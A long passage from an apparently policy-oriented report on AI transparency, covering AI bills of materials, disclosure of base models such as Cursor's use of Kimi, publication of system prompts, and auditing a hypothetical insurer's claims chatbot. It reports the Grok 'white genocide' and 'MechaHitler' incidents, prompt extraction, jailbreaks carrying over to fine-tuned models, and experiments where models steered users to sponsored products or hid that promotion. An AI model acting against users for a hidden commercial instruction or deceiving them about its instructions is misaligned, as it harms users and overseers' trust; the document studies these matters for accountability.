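The Log4j search in the previous section took minutes because the component had the same name everywhere, the vendor could search its own program for it, and a public notice listed the flawed versions. Having one of those versions was also a fairly good sign of danger. How much of this carries over to AI applications depends on whether the component is an open-weight model, a hosted model or a prompt, though people who call an AIBOM an ingredient list assume that all of it does.

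### Stable names

An open-weight model is like a software package in that it is a set of files that a hash identifies exactly. The difficulty is the number of near-copies. Hugging Face had 2.9 million public models when Erfan and colleagues took their snapshot, more than 1.1 million of them added in 2025. The models with the most complete lists included many compressed or republished versions of well-known ones such as Llama and Gemma.

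Compressing a model changes its hash, so a search for a faulty model's hash would miss the compressed copies, which may well have the same fault. A search by lineage would find them if whoever made each copy recorded where it came from. Friedman and Leiserson note that lineage is hard to document when people have heavily retrained a model or merged several into one.

A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name. The insurer's software specifies Larkspur 2 with every message, but the insurer cannot verify that the model has the same weights it had last week.

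A system prompt is easy to identify exactly, because it is a fixed text that the insurer could hash. But no other company uses that text, so its name and hash mean nothing to outsiders. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a list for AI agents, which are applications that act through tools. The list records a hash of the prompt instead of its wording. Dutta and Moharir argue that a format that required companies to disclose proprietary prompts in full would fail in practice. A customer comparing two such lists could see that the prompt had changed, but not whether the insurer had corrected a comma or removed the ban on estimating payouts.

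### Access to the parts

A software vendor can list its components because it has the files, and so can a company that runs an open-weight model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes an AIBOM while an analysis is running in a secure research environment. The tool hashes the model file, records each library that the program loads and looks the libraries up in public vulnerability databases. The paper reports that 96.2% of the tool's matches were correct. The test took place in a simulated environment, on a locally available model that predicts cancer outcomes. An insurer renting Larkspur 2 would not have the model file, so it could use the tool only on its own software.

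Researchers can also identify the models used in large numbers of programs if the source code is public. Zhang and colleagues describe an inventory of libraries and pre-trained models extracted from 55,997 code repositories.

A model's weights do not reveal which datasets it was trained on, however, so those fields depend on what the developer chose to record. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers sign hashes of the training data, code, configuration and weights as they go. Anyone could then trace a model back to its data and detect later tampering. This would improve on a list that a developer writes from memory, but it only works for developers who adopt it before they start training. A developer could also sign an accurate record of a bad dataset, and *TAIBOM* cautions that "trusted" in its sense does not mean secure.

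The assumption mostly fails for hosted models. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information will often be missing for the models people use most.

The insurer can read its own system prompt in full, so the prompt is among the easiest parts of the chatbot to disclose accurately, apart from any instructions the developer adds on its own side. Lack of access therefore can't explain why the G7 template omits system prompts.

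### A catalogue of flaws

A component list is only useful in an emergency if someone also publishes a list of the components' known flaws. The G7 group says that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and that companies need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices.

The existing catalogues work as well for the ordinary software around a model as they do for any other software. The flaws that Radanliev and colleagues looked up were in this kind of software. Safronov and colleagues complain that SPDX and CycloneDX tie a flaw to a software package without showing which models were trained with that package, and their design adds that link.

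Some faults in models could go into a catalogue too. Attackers have hidden malicious code in model files, and a warning could list the hashes of the infected files. If someone planted harmful examples in a popular public dataset, researchers could use lists that recorded datasets and lineage to find the models trained on it and later models derived from those. This is probably the best argument for AIBOMs, at least for open-weight models, but it is weaker while so few lists name a dataset. Only 39% of those that Erfan and colleagues generated did.

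Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to catalogue. Suppose Larkspur 2 sometimes misstates policy exclusions when a customer writes in Welsh, perhaps once in thirty conversations. A differently worded system prompt might prevent the error altogether. The Log4j notice could list the versions to replace, but with Larkspur 2, companies would have to test their own applications, and those with no Welsh-speaking customers would have little to worry about.

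If the developer does fix a hosted model, the fix reaches every customer at once and the insurer has nothing to install. The insurer also doesn't need an AIBOM to learn that it uses Larkspur 2, because it pays for the model. If it had instead bought the finished chatbot from a vendor that rents the model, it might not know whose model it was using, much as companies didn't know they were running Log4j. A single line naming the model would then be useful.

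No public catalogue could cover the insurer's system prompt, which exists nowhere else. The exception would be a template that many companies had copied.

### From parts to risk

A match on an SBOM can be a false alarm, and an AIBOM is an even less reliable guide to danger because so much depends on what the application is allowed to do. Suppose a second insurer uses the same model, libraries and datasets, but lets its chatbot approve payments of up to £500 on its own. The two AIBOMs could be nearly identical, except that the second would list a payment tool among the system components. The G7 template has no field for whether a person must approve the payment.

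Dutta and Moharir tried to measure how much such lists miss. They checked 13 open-source agents against 14 categories of risk, such as misused credentials and missing approval steps. For each category that applied to an agent, they asked whether the fields in a given type of list would let a reviewer notice the risk. Ordinary SBOM fields exposed 10.5% of the applicable categories, AIBOM fields 20.9%, and the fields in their own format 100%.

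The perfect score means little, because the same researchers chose both the risks and the fields. The 20.9% also depends on their choice of risks, and AIBOMs would have scored much higher on a set weighted towards poisoned datasets and tampered models. But whatever the percentages, a reviewer who knows what an agent is made of still does not know what it has permission to do. *AgentFlow* (2026) reaches a similar view from analysing source code. It argues that a list for agents should show which agents can call which tools, and which tools can reach which data.

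Friedman and Leiserson accept much of this. They write that an AIBOM shows what a system consists of but cannot fully capture how it behaves at a given moment.

Knowing a model's exact identity helps somewhat. A buyer who has the name and hash of an open-weight model can look for published tests of that exact model. A buyer of a hosted model can search by name, but with less assurance that the tests still apply.

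The list is least informative about the system prompt. If the insurer deleted the prompt's ban on payout estimates, the chatbot might start promising customers money the same day. Its AIBOM could stay the same, except perhaps for the version number and the date of the last update. A hash of the prompt would at least show that the instructions had changed.

### Writing "unknown"

Supporters have a good reply to the complaint about gaps, which is that a stated gap is also information. Friedman and Leiserson want list authors to keep the fields they can't fill and mark them as known unknowns. They hope this would gradually shift norms towards openness, especially if buyers press for it. CISA similarly says that recipients can learn something useful about the software and the list's author from an explicit "unknown".

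If the bill of materials for an insurer's chatbot lists the model's version and hash as "unknown", a risk manager learns that the insurer cannot verify what it is running. The insurer could then ask the developer for notice of changes, or use an open-weight model for work where verification matters.

The reply is weaker if every hosted model gets the same "unknown", because the entries then can't help a buyer choose between hosted models, though they still distinguish them from open-weight ones. It also depends on people being willing to write "unknown". Nearly all the descriptions in the lists that Erfan and colleagues generated were placeholders, which count as complete in an automatic check of whether the field is present but are less useful to readers than "unknown" would have been.

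The insurer can also truthfully write "unknown" instead of "withheld" if it doesn't know what training data the developer used, even though the developer knows. A reader would then not learn that anyone had declined to share the information. But CISA's guidance allows one list to link to another. If the insurer's AIBOM linked to one written by the developer, the developer would have to list the training data or write "withheld".

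## Naming the base model

The insurer had to write "unknown" for most facts about its model, but it could give the name. An application provider that rents or downloads a model nearly always knows the model's name, so a rule requiring only the name would be one of the easiest to comply with. How much people would learn from it depends on how precise the name has to be.

### How precise a name can be

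The least specific disclosure that is still useful names only the model's developer. For example, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent AI agents, that HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, run only on OpenAI models and that the product selects the model automatically.

A family name narrows this to a line of related models, though people use family names loosely. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and in October announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model with further training. A vendor that says its product "runs on Kimi K3" could mean either model. An exact version is a single set of weights with its own number, date or hash.

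Disclosure for a fine-tuned model needs to name both the model and its base model. If an application uses a router, the disclosure needs to list every model the router can choose. One example is Opera Neon, a web browser that carries out tasks for its user. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* page quotes the company as saying that its main providers are OpenAI and Google, that it uses different models for different tasks, and that the mix can change. This tells customers the names of two developers but not which model versions the browser uses.

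Suppose the home insurer also licenses its claims chatbot to a smaller insurer, so the chatbot has a business buyer as well as policyholders. The table shows what each kind of name would add. The last two rows cover cases where the insurer has fine-tuned Larkspur 2 or added a cheaper model for easy questions.

| What the insurer names | Policyholder | Buyer | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Learns that another company made the model | Can check its own rules on suppliers | Knows whose announcements to follow |
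| Family: Larkspur 2 | Can look up reviews | Can find licence terms and published tests | Can tell that a warning about Larkspur 2 may matter |
| Exact version | Learns almost nothing more | Can tell which tests apply | Can match a warning to this version and try to reproduce the fault |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | Learns that the insurer altered the model | Knows which tests to repeat | Can check whether the parent's faults remain |
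| All models behind the router | Learns that answers come from different models | Has to review each model | Knows what to check, but needs a log to tell which model gave a particular answer |

A rule meant for the public could stop at the family, while a rule meant to help with incidents would need exact versions.

### What an application inherits

The argument for naming the base model rests on the idea that an application inherits the model's weaknesses, biases and licence terms. The evidence on weaknesses is fairly good. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that attacks that get past a base model's safeguards work better on models fine-tuned from it than attacks developed on unrelated models do. A security team that hears of such an attack on its base model therefore has good reason to test its own model, although the application's filters might still catch the attack.

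Biases can carry over too, but how much that matters depends on the task. Political censorship would be a serious defect in a history tutor but would rarely affect an answer about a burst hose. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Airbnb about its use of Chinese models. According to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, the lawmakers said that such models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not". They relied on an earlier committee report about DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, not on tests of Airbnb's assistant.

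Licence terms are the clearest case, because the licence specifies what carries over to derived products. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires a product derived from the model to display the model's name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that buys a derived product without knowing which model it is based on can't check whether the vendor complies.

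A model's weaknesses matter more when many products use it. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and they warn that an outage, a price rise or a decline in safety at one developer could affect many products at once. If providers named their models, a hospital that uses five AI tools could find out that four of them rely on the same model and would fail together if it failed.

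Even when an application names its base model, that model's own origins may be undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only seven of the 13 developers it covers disclose which other models theirs derive from.

### How often companies already name their models

For well-known agents, the model family is usually public. Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with companies to identify the model families behind nearly all 30 products. Nine of the agents let users choose among models from different developers, which is hard to do without naming the models. The amount of detail varies a good deal. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page lists specific releases, such as GPT-5.1, and notes that older ones are dropped over time, whereas Opera Neon gives its customers only the names of two companies.

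Disclosure is probably less common in the market as a whole than in the index, which covers popular, general-purpose agents and leaves out products built for a single field, such as a claims chatbot or a tool that summarises doctors' notes.

Company reports give a broader but less precise view. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to sort 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. Companies that name an AI supplier mostly name one of a small group, most often Microsoft. The researchers also needed a category for companies that rely on an outside supplier without naming it. In 2025, 45.2% of reports mentioned the company's own use of AI, but only 12.2% mentioned a risk from third-party AI.

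Companies write annual reports for investors, so readers shouldn't expect model version numbers in them. Even naming the supplier may not identify the model, since Microsoft, for example, sells access to models from several developers. Still, many boards seem to have thought more about adopting AI than about whose AI to use.

### Cursor and Kimi

The American company Anysphere makes the coding assistant Cursor. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, which it presented as its own model with "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention that Anysphere had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model.

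VentureBeat reports that within hours of the launch, a developer called Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request. One field contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. Cursor soon blocked this method, but Lee Robinson, one of its executives, had already confirmed the connection to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat and a later congressional inquiry credit an outside developer.

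Cursor had permission to use Kimi. Willison (2026) reproduced a post in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. It is less clear whether omitting Kimi's name broke the licence. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the clause about displaying the model's name and asked why the company hadn't complied. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the contract.

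Cursor has more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder, citing Bloomberg. They learned which model they were using because of a slip. Fynn noted that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection. Customers of the claims chatbot would have had even less chance of finding out, because the insurer's server contacts the developer and no request naming the model passes through a customer's computer. Outsiders can try to identify a model from its answers, but the result is less certain. A large buyer can ask the vendor, but a vendor that would rather not answer can refuse a small buyer.

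### Whether knowing would change anything

Less than six weeks after the discovery, the chairmen of the two House committees opened an inquiry into Anysphere and Airbnb in response (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*). They added the delivery company DoorDash in July and reported in November. According to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026), Anysphere had by then told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It had made no decision and set no timetable.

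This is good evidence that a base model's name can matter to a government and, through political pressure, to a provider. It is weaker evidence that the name matters to customers, because the committees' inquiry does not show how many customers left or would have chosen differently.

Businesses have the most to gain from knowing the base model before they commit. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, but that one built into a larger system could take up to six months. A buyer with a rule against certain suppliers would much rather learn the model's name before signing than have to replace it afterwards. The case for telling the general public is weaker, because someone like the customer with the ruined kitchen floor probably won't change insurers on learning that the base model is Larkspur 2.

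### Where a model comes from and where the data goes

People debating Chinese models often conflate two concerns. The first is that the developer may have trained censorship or a hidden weakness into the model. The second is who receives the text that users send. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) lists censorship and data security among the lawmakers' reasons for the inquiry, along with allegations that Chinese companies had trained models on the outputs of American ones.

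Airbnb's arrangement shows why a disclosure needs separate entries for the base model and where it is hosted. Constantin reports that the company runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Using Alibaba's weights does not in itself send those conversations to Alibaba, but running the weights on American servers does not remove anything that training put into them.

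Conversely, an American model may run in a data centre in another country, under that country's laws on access to data. A disclosure that said only "American model" would reassure customers without telling them which country's laws apply to their data. The disclosure should name the model's developer, the company that runs the model, and the country where it runs.

### Objections

A provider can generate its list of models automatically and keep older entries in a log, because its software has to specify a model, or a rule for choosing one, whenever it sends a request. DoorDash, for example, was able to tell Congress that it had 25 Chinese model families in real use, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Some providers would object that models change too fast for any published name to stay accurate. That is a fair objection to listing exact versions on a public page, particularly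 for a product like Opera Neon that switches between models. If a developer changes a hosted model without announcing it, only the developer could identify the new version.

Commercial sensitivity is a harder objection, because a provider's choice of supplier can affect its bargaining position and reputation. The Decoder suggests that Cursor kept quiet because naming Kimi would have meant admitting it could not build a frontier model by itself. VentureBeat adds that investors valued the company as an AI research business, and that using a Chinese base model was politically awkward. Both explanations are guesses. If they are right, they are poor grounds for secrecy, because a buyer or investor would want to know these facts. Naming the base model did not reveal how Cursor had done its own training, and the company later named Kimi K2.5 in a technical report. SpaceX completed its purchase of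 Cursor in August at an implied value of $60 billion. A provider with a good reason for discretion, such as an ongoing negotiation to change suppliers, could tell buyers in confidence.

Another problem is that the base model's name can mislead people when the model has been heavily fine-tuned. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Robinson's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the Kimi base. Sanger had said that Composer 2 would not help with taxes or write poems, so anyone who judged it by reviews of Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model, would have been misled.

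Leaving out the base model misled people too. Sanger had also told Bloomberg that Cursor trained the model exclusively on code, which can hardly have been true of the part that came from Kimi. "Composer 2, further trained by Cursor from Kimi K2.5" would have been accurate and taken one line. The share of computing power is also a poor guide to what the new model inherits. A weakness in the base model could survive extensive further training on code if none of that training affected it, and only testing the new model would show whether it had.

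Naming the base model also helps attackers guess which known weaknesses to try. For most prominent agents this helps only a little, because an attacker who guesses GPT, Claude or Gemini will usually be right. It helps more when a provider has chosen an obscure base model, especially one whose weights the attacker can download and study.

Buyers may also infer too much from a familiar model name. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to its base model, for only four of the 30 products. Staufer complains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many companies focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about what they have built on it. The smaller insurer could read every published test of Larkspur 2 and still not know that the chatbot has instructions to steer customers away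 from the phone.

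## Publishing the system prompt

If the insurer published its chatbot's system prompt, anyone could read the instruction to steer customers away from the phone. A few AI companies already publish their prompts voluntarily. xAI started doing so after a public scandal and had another scandal within two months, which makes it the most useful case for judging what a publication rule would achieve.

### What companies write in their prompts

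To find out what prompts contain, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 of them in July 2025. Only 32 came from official channels, mainly Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft. The rest came from popular collections on GitHub, and 1,107 of those belonged to custom GPTs, small chatbots that people set up on OpenAI's platform for one job, such as teaching German to beginners. The researchers coded 41 prompts by hand, used a language model to look for themes in the whole set, and settled on seven topics. The table pairs each topic with an example from a real prompt, taken from Neumann and colleagues, Willison, or *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI.

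| Topic | Example |
|---|---|
| Role and identity | The chatbot is Grok 3, built by xAI |
| Capabilities | Grok can analyse individual users' profiles on X |
| Communication style | ChatGPT's study mode should be warm and patient, and go easy on exclamation marks |
| Compliance, safety and security | Claude should not write graphic sexual or violent fiction, some of which an earlier prompt had allowed |
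| Deployment and operation | Claude Code should look up its own documentation when a user asks what it can do |
| Values and principles | Grok should answer from its own analysis, not from Elon Musk's stated beliefs |
| Response quality | Grok should look for sources on all sides of a question about current events |

Prompts for general products are often long. Anthropic's averaged nearly 12,000 characters, compared with about 2,800 for the custom GPTs. A much larger share of the text in the custom GPTs' prompts was about the chatbot's persona.

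Many lines in system prompts are harmless, and some are odd. OpenAI instructs its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. Other lines touch on contested subjects. In 2024 Google's image generator produced images of black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers. The AI Futures Project attributes this to a line in the prompt about adding different genders and ethnicities whenever the user had not specified them. The same passage told the model not to reveal the guidelines.

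None of the seven topics is commercial, but this is weak evidence that commercial instructions are rare. The researchers built their first list of themes from prompts that companies had released or that came with open-source products, and companies with instructions they would rather hide are unlikely to be in that sample. The insurer's instruction about phone calls would probably have counted as communication style.

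### How much a prompt can change

Even a mild suggestion in a system prompt can lead a model to act against the user's interests. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

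Models responded very differently to the same prompt. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models also recommended it more often to users whose messages suggested they were well off (64%) than to those whose messages suggested they were poor (49%). Someone who read the prompt would have learned about the commission but could not have predicted either pattern.

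Knowing about the commission could still help travellers, because they can counter its effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models with similar results, and found that a short request from the user was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendation.

These experiments measured what models recommend, not what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied people's choices. Its 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, chose a book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of its users noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the promotion,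 only 40.7% picked a sponsored book, but fewer people noticed the bias.

In another version, people got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. The share choosing a sponsored book fell only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. If a label next to the product does so little, a system prompt published on a separate web page will directly protect very few shoppers. Publication would have to work mainly by changing what companies are willing to write in their prompts.

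System prompts also affect how a model describes people. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 by telling them that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness. This information was in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's own message in others. Each model then wrote 200 words about every group, and software scored how negative the text was. In five of the six models, the user's group affected the scores more when it was given in the system prompt. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user mentioned being a socialist, it described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right.

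The researchers also had the models rank cases for scarce resources such as donor organs. Again in five of the six models, identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those the model gave when it knew nothing about the user.

The paper attributes these differences to where the information appeared, but the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction may account for much of the effect. This hardly matters for disclosure, because either way two sentences that the user never saw turned a neutral description into a partisan one.

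### Who publishes

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, checked whether eight large developers published their system prompts. Anthropic and xAI did so for their main products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their most advanced systems.

Anthropic has published its Claude chat prompts since August 2024. Willison found in May 2025 that, besides the gaps described earlier, the published text left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The published prompts don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface (API), because those companies write their own prompts.

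xAI posts the prompts for several versions of Grok on GitHub, where anyone may reuse them. They include the text that xAI itself adds when other companies use Grok through the API.

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, which conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's entry for xAI. The claim would not have been true in July 2025, when Willison quoted from xAI's published prompts. xAI may have stopped maintaining its collection since then, or Willison may not have considered it reliable enough to count.

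OpenAI is more open about its tools for programmers than about ChatGPT. It publishes the prompt files for the command-line version of Codex, and the French developer Mistral does the same for its coding tool, Vibe. People have also extracted ChatGPT prompts by asking for them. When OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, Willison asked for the full prompt several times in different ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably real. But users can't rely on companies to keep allowing this.

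### Grok in 2025

xAI's troubles with prompts began before it published any. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, users of X discovered that a change to the prompt had stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Musk owns xAI. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, and the company reversed it. Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected, because users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do.

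At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Informed Comment (2025) reports that these included questions about baseball, Medicaid and the new pope, and that Grok often repeated debunked claims about violence against white farmers. The replies were so absurd that people could tell something was wrong without reading the prompt.

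Within two days, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company said that an employee had bypassed its code review, but it did not name the employee or disclose the instruction. When users asked Grok for the instruction, it produced a passage about accepting the genocide narrative as real, "even if the query is unrelated". The passage is consistent with Grok's behavior, but language models can invent such text. xAI then put Grok's current prompts on GitHub.

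In the second week of July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to stop Grok from posting hate speech. This time the prompts were public, and on 10 July Willison picked out two lines as the likely cause. In one, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. In the other, which xAI had deleted the day before, it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

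Two days later, xAI blamed different instructions. One of them read "You tell it like it is" and described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Those words did not appear anywhere in the published history, which is why an experienced reader had blamed the wrong lines. Willison thought that xAI was updating the collection by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. It is unknown whether anyone left the text out on purpose.

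Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes", but the company gave that explanation in May, and Willison's account of the July post-mortem does not include it. The prompt may also not fully explain the behaviour. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, pointed out that a small change to a prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism, which suggests that Grok's training had left it more susceptible.

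### The argument that publication deters abuse

In an essay written after the May incident, the AI Futures Project argues that companies can use hidden instructions against their users. It says companies would not write such instructions in a public prompt, because people would notice them.

Companies can clearly use system prompts to serve their own interests. The flight and book experiments show how well commercial instructions work, and the February change to Grok is a real case of an instruction that protected a company's owner from criticism. How often companies do this is much less certain, because the public would rarely find out about a prompt that quietly served the company.

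Whether people would notice depends on who reads the prompts. In a survey of 109 English-speaking AI users by Neumann and colleagues, 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, although a fifth of all respondents said it depended on the situation. Nearly three-quarters accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks. When asked what form disclosure should take, 27% chose the full prompt and 23% a summary. But these are stated preferences from people who had just been answering questions about prompts, and few users are likely to read a 12,000-character prompt before using an application.

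A few enthusiasts may be enough to scrutinize a famous product's prompts. Willison turned Anthropic's archive into a set of files that shows every edit, and used it to write detailed notes on what had changed between two versions of Claude. The insurer's claims chatbot has no such following. A consumer group or a journalist might search hundreds of insurers' prompts for the word "phone", but only if the insurers had to publish them in a searchable form. The instruction might also look innocent. "Mention the online form first" could be good service or a way to wear people down, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text alone.

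Publication can also deter only the instructions that a company would be ashamed of, and companies differ a good deal in what shames them. Exposure can at least get a bad instruction removed, as it did when xAI reversed the February change after users found it. It had less effect in July, when xAI, evidently not embarrassed, put back a line on politically incorrect claims much like the one it had deleted.

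A company could also publish a false prompt. A reader of the AI Futures Project essay asked what would stop a firm from posting a pleasant prompt and running a nasty one, perhaps with an instruction to recite the published version to anyone who asks. The essay answers that companies could also lie about car emissions or calories but mostly don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish lies more severely than silence. It also calls for legal protection for whistleblowers. This is reasonable for a large developer with hundreds of staff who might object, but at a small application provider, one person may write the prompt and nobody else may see it.

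The essay would let companies black out dangerous material in the system prompts they publish, such as a list of bomb-making methods that the model must not discuss. Companies would have to explain the omission, and outside experts would have to confirm that the hidden part contained nothing else.

### Moving the instruction somewhere else

The AI Futures Project concedes that a patient developer who had to publish its prompt could still manipulate opinion by training the model to do so, which would be subtler and which no rule about prompts would cover. But training takes weeks or months, so it would not suit an executive acting on impulse. The AI Futures Project therefore asks developers to also publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, and says OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less done so.

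That reply works for companies that train models but is much weaker for application providers, who can put an instruction somewhere other than the prompt just as quickly. If the insurer moved the line about phone calls from the prompt to the page of internal guidance that its software retrieves, the chatbot would probably behave much as before, but the published prompt would no longer show the instruction. Or the insurer could give the model no such instruction and have the final filter delete the phone number from every reply.

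Some substitutes for an instruction in the system prompt work less well. In one version of the book experiment, the chatbot showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. Only 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, little more than with the search page. A shop that had to remove its instruction to persuade and could only reorder its product list would therefore lose most of the effect, but it would keep the full effect if it could hide the same instruction in a product database.

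Behaviour can also come from outside the prompt without anyone planning it. In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". When asked its opinion on a topic, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said because, by xAI's account, it reasoned that it should align itself with the company. No line in the prompt caused either problem, although xAI tried to fix both by adding new lines.

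A rule that covered only the text labelled "system prompt" would therefore be easy to evade. A better rule would cover every standing instruction the provider writes for the model, wherever the software inserts it, and any filter that changes the answer afterwards. The insurer would then have to publish its guidance page, but not the customer's policy. No rule of this kind would reveal instructions hidden in the model's weights, so those would have to be found by testing how the application behaves.

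Publishing the prompt still has some value, because people sometimes change it hastily. xAI said someone altered Grok's prompt without permission in both February and May 2025. A public copy that updated automatically would have exposed either change within minutes, including to xAI's managers.

### Prompts with blanks and several authors

Many applications don't have one fixed prompt. The Grok prompt that xAI published in May 2025 is a template. It includes the lines about web search only if search is switched on, and the lines about memory only if the user has enabled memory. With memory on, Grok can also use the user's earlier conversations. Grok can therefore receive different instructions when two people ask the same question, and neither version matches the public file exactly.

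The text that fills the blanks in a prompt template can matter more than the fixed text. Suppose the insurer's prompt has a slot for a "customer profile", which its software fills with a note such as "long-standing customer, unlikely to switch". Publishing the template would reveal the slot but not the note. Customers would need to see their own completed prompts to read it. The insurer could show each customer their own version when they log in, which wouldn't expose anyone else's data.

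Other prompts come from the application provider's customers. The smaller insurer that licenses the claims chatbot might add a paragraph, and the people who make custom GPTs write theirs on OpenAI's platform. Requiring the developer or the platform to publish "the prompt" would miss most of this text or make one company publish another's work. It makes more sense for each company to disclose the instructions it writes.

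The public can see all of an application's instructions only if the model's developer also publishes any it has added. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API, though he had not supplied it. Another user then extracted what appeared to be a hidden prompt containing the date and a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison could not confirm the text and wanted OpenAI to document it. An insurer using GPT-5 for its chatbot at the time could have published only the instructions it wrote itself, while one using Grok could also have pointed customers to the instructions xAI added.

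## Auditing an application and checking its disclosures

An auditor can measure the claims chatbot's behavior without the insurer's help. It is harder to find out why the chatbot behaves that way, or whether the insurer has described it truthfully, and both depend on how much access the auditor gets.

### Four levels of access to the claims chatbot

Suppose customers with Polish names complain that the chatbot too often tells them their policy doesn't cover the damage. A consumer group hires an auditor, who invents 1,000 claims and writes two copies of each, one with an English name and one with a Polish name.

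At the first level, the auditor submits both sets of claims through the public interface and counts the refusals, which come to 20% for English names and 30% for Polish ones. With 1,000 claims in each set, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so the complaint is justified. Even this test requires the auditor to have test accounts, because the chatbot looks up each customer's policy.

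The auditor still can't tell whether the gap comes from the model, the system prompt, the page of internal guidance or a filter. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof that answers alone cannot settle this, however many questions the auditor asks. For example, a model might call a certain claim "covered" 80% of the time, and the insurer's software might adjust the model's word probabilities to bring that down to 70%. A different model that says "covered" 70% of the time with no adjustment would give the same answers at the same rates. The same construction works for any pattern of answers, provided the first model has some chance of producing each one.

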